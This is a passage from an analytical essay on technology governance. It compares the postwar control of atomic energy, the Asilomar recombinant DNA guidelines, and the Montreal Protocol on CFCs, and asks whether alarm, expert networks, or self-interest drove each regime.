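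Yet Congress could not openly debate the atomic bomb until the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that it existed. A public test could in principle have revealed this too, but the bombing also showed what the weapon did to a city. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that support for radical international schemes grew as people came to expect atomic weapons in any future major war. The bombing also made the scientists more prominent, which helped them get a hearing from newspapers and officials. The shock of Hiroshima therefore made their warnings more effective, and it is artificial to ask whether the shock or the warnings were the sole cause.

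Access to government also mattered. Szilard made no progress with the federal uranium committee in 1940, and the Franck group failed to persuade officials in June 1945. Bush and Conant, who held government posts, were discussing the clauses of a bill a few weeks later. Haas's theory of expert networks predicts this pattern. But once the public knew about the bomb, scientists without such posts helped defeat the bill that Bush and Conant had supported.

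From the evidence, I think Hiroshima determined when Congress acted and how easily it accepted a drastic law, but the Manhattan Project had already supplied most of the law's content.

### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 Act dealt only with the United States. In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed an international plan. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international agency control only the activities that were dangerous to international security, leaving other research free. The agency, a new United Nations authority, would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for producing fissionable material, and would supply nuclear fuel to national power stations. Inspectors who found a country running its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would know it was illegal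 without having to determine its purpose.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch added penalties for violations. The Australian cable *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* quotes his speech to the UN in June, in which he said that "the matter of punishment" lay at the heart of security. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto penalties, but Baruch wanted no veto over penalties for atomic violations.

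The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported to Washington (Smith, 1946). The United States would keep its bombs until international control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. On 30 December the UN's atomic commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported at the time that Gromyko would probably oppose it in the Security Council.

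Baruch's attack on the veto made agreement harder, but a milder plan might have failed too. According to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) adds that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring. Both governments understood the danger, and experts had given them a detailed scheme built around a real control point, but neither trusted the other enough to give up the weapon or the chance of getting it.

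### Private reactors and limited liability

The 1946 Act left almost no room for a private nuclear power industry, because it banned licences for any activity that produced plutonium, as reactors do. Eisenhower changed direction in December 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to share civilian nuclear technology. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a response to proposals for an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one, the historian Röhrlich says that Eisenhower also wanted to draw public attention away from military uses of the atom and to shape the new world order.

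In August 1954, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 703* (1954) replaced the state monopoly on reactors with a licensing system. Companies could own reactors if they obtained a construction permit and a licence, and the public could ask for hearings. Plutonium was as useful in a bomb as it had been in 1946, but by 1954 the Soviet Union had the bomb, Britain had tested one, and American companies wanted to sell reactors abroad.

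Those companies still worried about lawsuits. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, while insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Congress said the act was meant to protect the public and encourage the industry. So fear of a catastrophe led to special treatment for the industry, which faced stricter rules on building reactors but had less liability for accidents.

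### Inspecting other countries' material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. That was more than a decade after Hiroshima, which is one reason Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people involved in the early nuclear age did not believe they could stop it.

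By 1960 the main worry was how many countries might acquire nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have the bomb by the end of 1964. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons.

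This division helps explain why the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. Trager writes that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Washington and Moscow both gained from preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and neither had to give anything up immediately.

Inspection works much like an audit, in the way that Franck's group had suggested. The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each material, meaning roughly the amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the figures from the agency's 2022 glossary:

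| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 600 kg and ships out 550 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If inspectors measure 246 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for, which is half a significant quantity. That doesn't prove theft, since plutonium sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. A 1% error in measuring the 600 kg received could alone put the accounts off by 6 kg. At a plant receiving 6,000 kg, the same percentage error could put them off by 60 kg, or more than seven significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

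The amounts are much larger for ordinary reactor fuel. At 4% enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 is spread through 1,875 kg of uranium (75 ÷ 0.04), and someone would still have to enrich it further to make a bomb.

Nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2023, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Rosenthal and Stern don't credit any single tool for this, since alliances, sanctions and export controls also gave countries reasons not to build weapons. Trager notes that some critics think sharing civilian technology led countries to build weapons they would not otherwise have built. The critics' best-known example is India, which in 1974 exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

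### Tightening and loosening reactor rules

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and by the early 1970s critics inside and outside Congress saw a conflict of interest. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The reform addressed a flaw in the institution, not an increase in the danger from reactors.

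In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public, which surveys had already found to be unusually afraid of nuclear power. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required better operator training, redesigned control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. It did all this under its existing powers.

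Regulation added cost and delay, but it was only part of the reason the nuclear industry declined. Critics say that the NRC stifled the industry. It approved no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, and builders complained that requirements changed while they were building. But orders had started to fall before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

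The critics have recently won much of what they wanted. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 ordered what the NRC describes as a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set an eighteen-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

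Some changes are already final. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that in October the NRC made the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, a rule that lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. In November it announced a rule narrowing the work of its independent safety advisers to novel designs and other significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

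Supporters argue that newer designs are safer, so the technology has changed a little since 1979, but the basic hazard of a reactor core is the same. Officials now give more weight to the drawbacks of caution. Companies still need a licence before they can build a reactor, and the reforms keep the rules on restricted data and the inspection of other countries' plutonium.

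## Recombinant DNA: a pause called by the scientists themselves

In 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and their colleagues complied. Nobody had fallen ill, and no government had asked for a pause. Leo Szilard had asked for less in 1939, when he failed to persuade a handful of physicists to withhold their papers on fission.

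### Cutting and joining DNA

Before recombinant DNA, biologists could move genes mostly between organisms that breed with or infect one another. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Each cut leaves a single strand at the end, which sticks to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. A biologist could now cut a gene out of toad DNA and use the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. The toad gene would stick in the gap, and a bacterium that took up the ring would soon have millions of descendants carrying the gene.

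The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, because biologists knew it well. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, where they swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes or antibiotic resistance would leave the laboratory in somebody's intestines, reproduce and spread, and that nobody would be able to get rid of it.

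### Berg's experiment and the 1974 letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz also wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply in bacteria. She described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg asked other scientists, found that some were also uneasy, and in the autumn postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

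There was little evidence of danger. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists together to discuss tumour viruses. They had seen no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans.

EcoRI revived the worry by making such experiments easy. In June 1973 Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. In about half an hour the next morning, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and agreed to publish the request. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study.

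Berg's committee published its answer in July 1974 as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The signers asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

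*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that some scientists disagreed with the pause, but all of them observed it. It probably helped that the pause was narrow and short, and that Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the method, signed the letter.

### The conference at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and Berg had settled the guest list himself. Sixteen journalists and a few lawyers also attended. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the participants never formally discussed it.

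For two days the participants argued about how dangerous each kind of experiment was, which nobody could know without doing the experiments. To get round this, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted the use of bacteria and plasmids weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Safety would then depend less on careful staff and sealed rooms.

On the third evening the lawyers explained that if somebody got hurt, a laboratory could be sued for negligence and the Secretary of Labor might end up writing the rules for recombinant DNA. Fredrickson says that after this the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and just before lunch the next day Berg asked for a show of hands on it. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Cohen, who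 refused to approve wording he had not seen.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the final version of the organisers' statement, recommended that most work go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions were to start strict and change as scientists learned more. The statement also recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

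### Weapons and the agenda

The organisers kept military uses and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants worried about biological weapons but expected the subject to cause overreaction. They said they left it out because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it.

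That treaty bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that it has no provision for checking whether countries comply. It came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly planning to use recombinant DNA in weapons while its scientists attended the conference. As the conference closed, a Soviet delegate remarked that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

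The people who wrote the rules therefore knew about dual use and chose to address only accidents. Dual use may have added to the unease, but it can't explain what the rules required. Leaving weapons out also made agreement easier, because a laboratory head can carry out a rule about air filters, while a rule about weapons research would have needed government consent.

### How an experiment got its level

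The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. It acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that the conditions were stricter than the Asilomar statement would have required. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA.

Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* got two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, an isolated building or suite designed for maximum containment. P3 required safety cabinets and a room with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed inward.

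The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which does not usually settle in a healthy gut. EK2 required a bacterium or plasmid weakened enough that the added DNA had less than about one chance in 100 million of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. An EK3 system also had to pass tests in animals.

Suppose a biologist wanted to copy the hen's gene for an egg-white protein. In a "shotgun" experiment she would chop up all the hen's DNA, put the pieces into bacteria and search for the colony with the right gene. Most of the pieces would be unknown, and one might come from a hidden virus. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out what she would need at each stage:

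| What goes into the bacteria | Containment required |
|---|---|
| All the hen's DNA, in pieces | P3 and EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| A copied gene from the shotgun experiment, after thorough tests show it is harmless | P2 and EK1 |

The same shotgun experiment with adult monkey DNA required either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3, because viruses in monkey tissue seemed more likely to infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do this work. The ranking was informed guesswork. One working group brought a containment scheme to Asilomar that Fredrickson himself calls arbitrary.

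### A condition of funding

A scientist applying for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazard and state the containment she would use, and her university had to certify its facilities. The guidelines were binding only as a condition of federal funding. They were not law, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, but an agency could enforce them on researchers who took federal money. Other federal funders, including the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department, applied them to their own grantees.

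A drug company that paid for its own research had no legal duty to follow these guidelines, and no federal official could require it to report or stop an experiment. Imperiale and Casadevall say that private companies complied voluntarily. They had some reason to, since ignoring a published safety standard would look bad in court after an accident.

On the three tests for a bespoke regime, recombinant DNA had a dedicated body (the NIH advisory committee) and rules about who could make what, though the rules bound only people with federal funding. Liability law did not change. Federal funding was the control point, which worked because university scientists with federal grants did most of the early research. It could not work as well once companies took up the technique.

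### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the work altogether. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at containment levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium and asked a citizens' board to review the research.

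The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously recommended letting the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted in favour. The ordinance it adopted applied to "institutions proposing recombinant DNA research", regardless of who funded the research. A company in Cambridge therefore had legal duties that a company elsewhere might not have.

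These duties did not drive companies away. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry, which now has its densest cluster there. Clear rules probably helped partly by giving firms less reason to fear a sudden ban.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy, and [that] they were making it in private", as quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*. In 1977 he sponsored a bill to create a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Non-biologists would have held six of the commission's eleven seats.

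Many researchers had asked Congress for a law that spring, because they preferred one national standard to a different rule in every town. But they turned against the Senate version, Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The main dispute was over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard insisted that they should, and formed a lobbying group called Friends of DNA with two other universities. Kennedy wanted to let towns like Cambridge set stricter rules. By June 1978 the bill was deadlocked, and Senate aides thought Kennedy might drop it, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*.

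A more modest House bill would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to everyone for two years. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, presented it as a way out of the previous autumn's "legislative morass". Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson also asked the health secretary to impose the guidelines on industry under an existing public-health law, but his department's lawyers advised that this might exceed his authority. None of the bills passed. Supporters disagreed about what a law should contain, the universities lobbied hard, and many scientists were becoming less afraid.

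### Less fear and looser rules

In June 1977, a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, included people who knew more about gut infections than most molecular biologists did. They concluded that the E. coli strain K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Some of the evidence had been available at Asilomar, but participants there had too little time to absorb it. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so most animal genes would not work in a bacterium.

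Scientists at the NIH then tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some other constructions caused infection when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself.

The NIH made its first substantial relaxation of the rules at the end of 1978, a few months before the polyoma results appeared in print, so the decision must have rested largely on expert judgement. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira that the NIH was acting "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and that its director wanted the looser rules in place before Congress legislated. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals were older than the bills. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines put few constraints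 on recombinant DNA research.

### Alarm or self-protection

On one reading the scientists' alarm caused the rules. On another, the scientists were protecting themselves from stricter law.

The order of events supports the first explanation. Pollack objected in 1971 and the New Hampshire conference voted in 1973, when no legislature was considering a bill. The 1974 letter asked for an NIH committee, and the NIH created one. Four years later its rules still followed the Asilomar plan of matching containment to risk. Haas's theory of expert networks predicts this sequence. Publishing the alarm also helped bring in the Cambridge council and Congress, which makes it less likely that the scientists were trying to avoid outside control.

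The second reading fits what happened at Asilomar better. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, warned there that the recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled in a Michigan Public report (2025) that the panel had told the scientists "there would be others who would step in" if they did not take the lead. The historian Susan Wright goes further in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*. She says the conference was meant to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls, and that military, industrial and medical uses had to stay off the agenda for that reason. The 1974 letter gives her some support, because it had asked the NIH for guidelines seven months before the Asilomar meeting.

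Alarm explains why there were rules at all, and self-protection helps explain why they were voluntary, technical and administered by the agency that funded the research. Neither motive would have achieved much without that agency. The lobbying of 1977 and 1978 is the clearest case of self-interest, but the guidelines already existed by then.

Debate about the conference resumed around its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Imperiale and Casadevall call the guidelines "a remarkable success story", but say the original fears "appear to have been greatly overstated". Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks the conference's lasting legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule. Even if the scientists were wrong about the facts, they did not necessarily overreact in 1974. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by the later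 absence of accidents, because the participants could not have known about it.

### Mirror life

Biologists recently issued a similar warning about mirror bacteria. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect one, and its natural predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, wrote in *Science* urging others not to create one. The synthetic biologist John Glass says almost everyone agrees that it is "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

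*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions on mirror life. Two years after the warning, though, policy discussions were still at an early stage. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror life in ten to thirty years. In 1974, by contrast, laboratories could already do the experiments that worried Berg, and the NIH could attach conditions to most of the grants. With mirror life there is no such immediate decision to make, and a ban would have to leave room for research on mirror molecules, which may lead to new medicines.

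## CFCs: a treaty before the harm was fully established

In the summer of 1974, two chemists in California warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Other people made and sold these gases, so the chemists needed companies and governments to act, whereas the biologists who called for a pause that summer could stop the experiments themselves. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, although scientists still disagreed about what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica.

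### How a very stable gas destroys ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. Chemists at General Motors developed them around 1930 for refrigerators, which had used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide that could poison people if they leaked. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them to push hairspray out of cans, make the bubbles in plastic foam, cool cars and clean circuit boards.

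Because they are so stable, nothing in the lower air breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms (O₃), while the oxygen people breathe has two (O₂). High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule, and two reactions follow:

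1. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom acts as a catalyst and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound.

Over Antarctica the process is different and much faster. In winter, strong winds called the polar vortex trap very cold air there, and clouds form in it, according to NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency. Stable chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms in spring. Single oxygen atoms are scarce then, but two ClO molecules can pair up, and sunlight breaks the pair and frees both chlorine atoms. No model had predicted this before scientists found the hole.

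CFCs leave the atmosphere slowly. If emissions stopped completely, the fraction remaining after *t* years would be e^(−t/τ), where τ is the gas's average lifetime. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 52 years, so about 38% of it would remain after 50 years.

| Gas | Main uses | Lifetime | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Foam, spray cans | 52 years | 38% |
| CFC-12 | Refrigeration, car air conditioning, spray cans | 102 years | 61% |
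| CFC-113 | Cleaning electronics | 93 years | 58% |

CFC emissions continue after production stops because old building insulation and landfills keep leaking, according to a NASA and NOAA report quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). Even steady production makes the problem worse for decades. World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 hardly grew between 1975 and 1985, but the amount in the air nearly doubled.

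### From spray cans to the Vienna Convention

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic. The total seemed to be about as much as industry had ever made. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where it would all go. In June 1974 they published a paper in *Nature* predicting from laboratory chemistry that CFCs would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet measured any loss. That September they called publicly for an end to CFCs in spray cans.

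DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, replied that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. Many shoppers didn't wait for that evidence, and sales of spray cans fell. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all American aerosols. Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans. Aerosols were easy to give up because butane and similar propellants cost less than CFCs, and switching to a roll-on deodorant was very little trouble. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents continued as before.

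The science then seemed to become less alarming. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone if emissions continued. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The estimates changed because chemists kept measuring other reaction rates more accurately, though their view of the catalytic cycle stayed the same. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely.

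Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to do research and share information, but did not require them to cut CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, like their own. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have restricted its producers little because their factories had spare capacity. The two sides agreed to continue negotiating.

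Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone over their station in October had fallen to about two-thirds of its earlier thickness. NASA satellite data soon showed that the ozone hole was the size of a continent.

### What negotiators knew in September 1987

When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they knew that the ozone hole was real and that chlorine was the leading suspected cause. In 1986, an expedition led by the American chemist Susan Solomon had found much more reactive chlorine over Antarctica than ordinary theory predicted.

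The negotiators did not know that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is most active. The computer models used in the talks could not reproduce the hole, so the negotiators agreed to leave it out of their calculations and relied on forecasts of a gradual worldwide ozone loss. Nobody had yet reliably observed that loss or shown that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground.

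On the day of the signing, a NASA research aircraft flying from Chile entered the hole and recorded ozone dropping almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced the expedition's first findings at the end of the month, too late for proof about the hole to have produced the treaty. The hole may still have hurried the delegates along, since they had all read about it, even if they had agreed to leave it out of the negotiations. But it fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event poorly, because scientists found it in a series of measurements and took more than two years to explain it.

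### The first cuts and DuPont's reversal

The Protocol covered five CFCs. Industrial countries would freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze their consumption of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

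Three senators had asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led panel of more than 100 scientists reported that human-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and that ozone had also fallen over the heavily populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

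Governments then agreed at London in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and at Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Governments had agreed to the 1987 cuts in anticipation of harm, but they adopted the complete phase-out in response to measured harm.

### The treaty's working parts

The limits apply to a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. Each gas is weighted by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, so a country can cut the uses that are cheapest to replace, as long as its weighted total stays under the limit. Production has separate limits.

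The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the schedule for a gas already on the list, without a new treaty. The change binds every member, including any that voted against it, although the parties have always decided by consensus. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years, so the parties could start with limited controls in 1987 and strengthen them later.

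The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Without these restrictions, a non-member could have built new CFC factories and taken over the customers that members gave up. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. They later stopped selling CFCs to them and buying their refrigerators and car air conditioners that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. The pressure to join grew with each new member, because the market left to non-members shrank. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics, joined in 1992.

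The threat was not enough to bring China and India into the treaty, because both wanted to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people who had none. They held out for money, and joined after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals in poorer countries. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office.

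Checking compliance is easier than with plutonium, because anything released ends up in air that other countries can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, when production should have been close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The monitoring network still has gaps, especially in the global South, and in November the parties failed to agree on how to run new stations.

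### Which explanation fits

CFCs meet all three tests for a bespoke regime. They have their own treaty, the treaty limits who may produce them, and it restricts a legal product without requiring anyone to prove in court that the product injured them.

Of the five features, irreversibility and expert alarm were clearly present. Autonomy was absent, since CFCs do not reproduce. CFCs also had no hostile use. Armed forces cleaned electronics with CFC-113 and put halon extinguishers in tanks, but no country had to give up a weapon to join the treaty, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan. The CFC case shows that a technology can get its own regime without autonomy or dual use.

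#### Expert networks

Peter Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials shaped the American position and, through it, the treaty. Its members worked in or advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and the UN Environment Programme. The timing fits his account. In November 1986, when industry was prepared to accept only a limit on growth, the State Department approved a negotiating position that began with a freeze and ended with cuts of up to 95%. Governments to which such specialists had less access, including Britain's and France's, stayed closer to their chemical companies' positions.

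The experts agreed on less than the word "consensus" suggests. They shared a view of the catalytic cycle and believed that waiting was risky because the gases would stay in the air so long, but they did not agree about the hole. The Academy had predicted far greater harm in 1979, and no treaty followed. If the size of the predicted harm had driven policy, the treaty should have come earlier. Access to government seems to have mattered more.

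#### Costs and benefits

Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States led on ozone but rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because Americans stood to gain enormously from the ozone treaty and to lose from Kyoto. He takes the ozone figures from the EPA and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Benefits to the US ($ billion) | Costs to the US ($ billion) |
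|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

The second row implies that the United States should have cut CFCs even if no other country did. Most of the benefit comes from skin-cancer deaths avoided up to 2165, which is a very long forecast, but the treaty would still have paid for itself if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, objects that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide.

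The EPA didn't finish its full analysis until 1988, after the signing, but officials had economic evidence for controls before then. In the spring of 1987, when some of President Reagan's cabinet were trying to weaken the American position, his Council of Economic Advisers reported that the cancer deaths avoided were worth far more than the controls would cost, even on industry's estimates. Reagan approved a strong position in June. The State Department had chosen that position months earlier, so the economic evidence probably did more to protect it from opponents in the cabinet than to shape it.

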